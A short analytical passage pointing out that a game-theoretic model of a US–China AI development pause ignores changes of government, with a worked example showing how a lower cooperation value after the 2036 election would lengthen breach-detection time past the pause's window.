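The model also leaves out changes of government. In the AI Futures Project scenario that inspired it, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, a period that includes the 2036 American presidential election. Suppose a new government in either country valued cooperation at 2.2 instead of 2.5, with everything else as in the example. By the model's formulas, the time needed to detect a breach would rise from 6.9 to 13.6 months, longer than the 12 months available even on the first day of the pause. The agreement could then no longer hold, although neither country had cheated and the technology had not changed.
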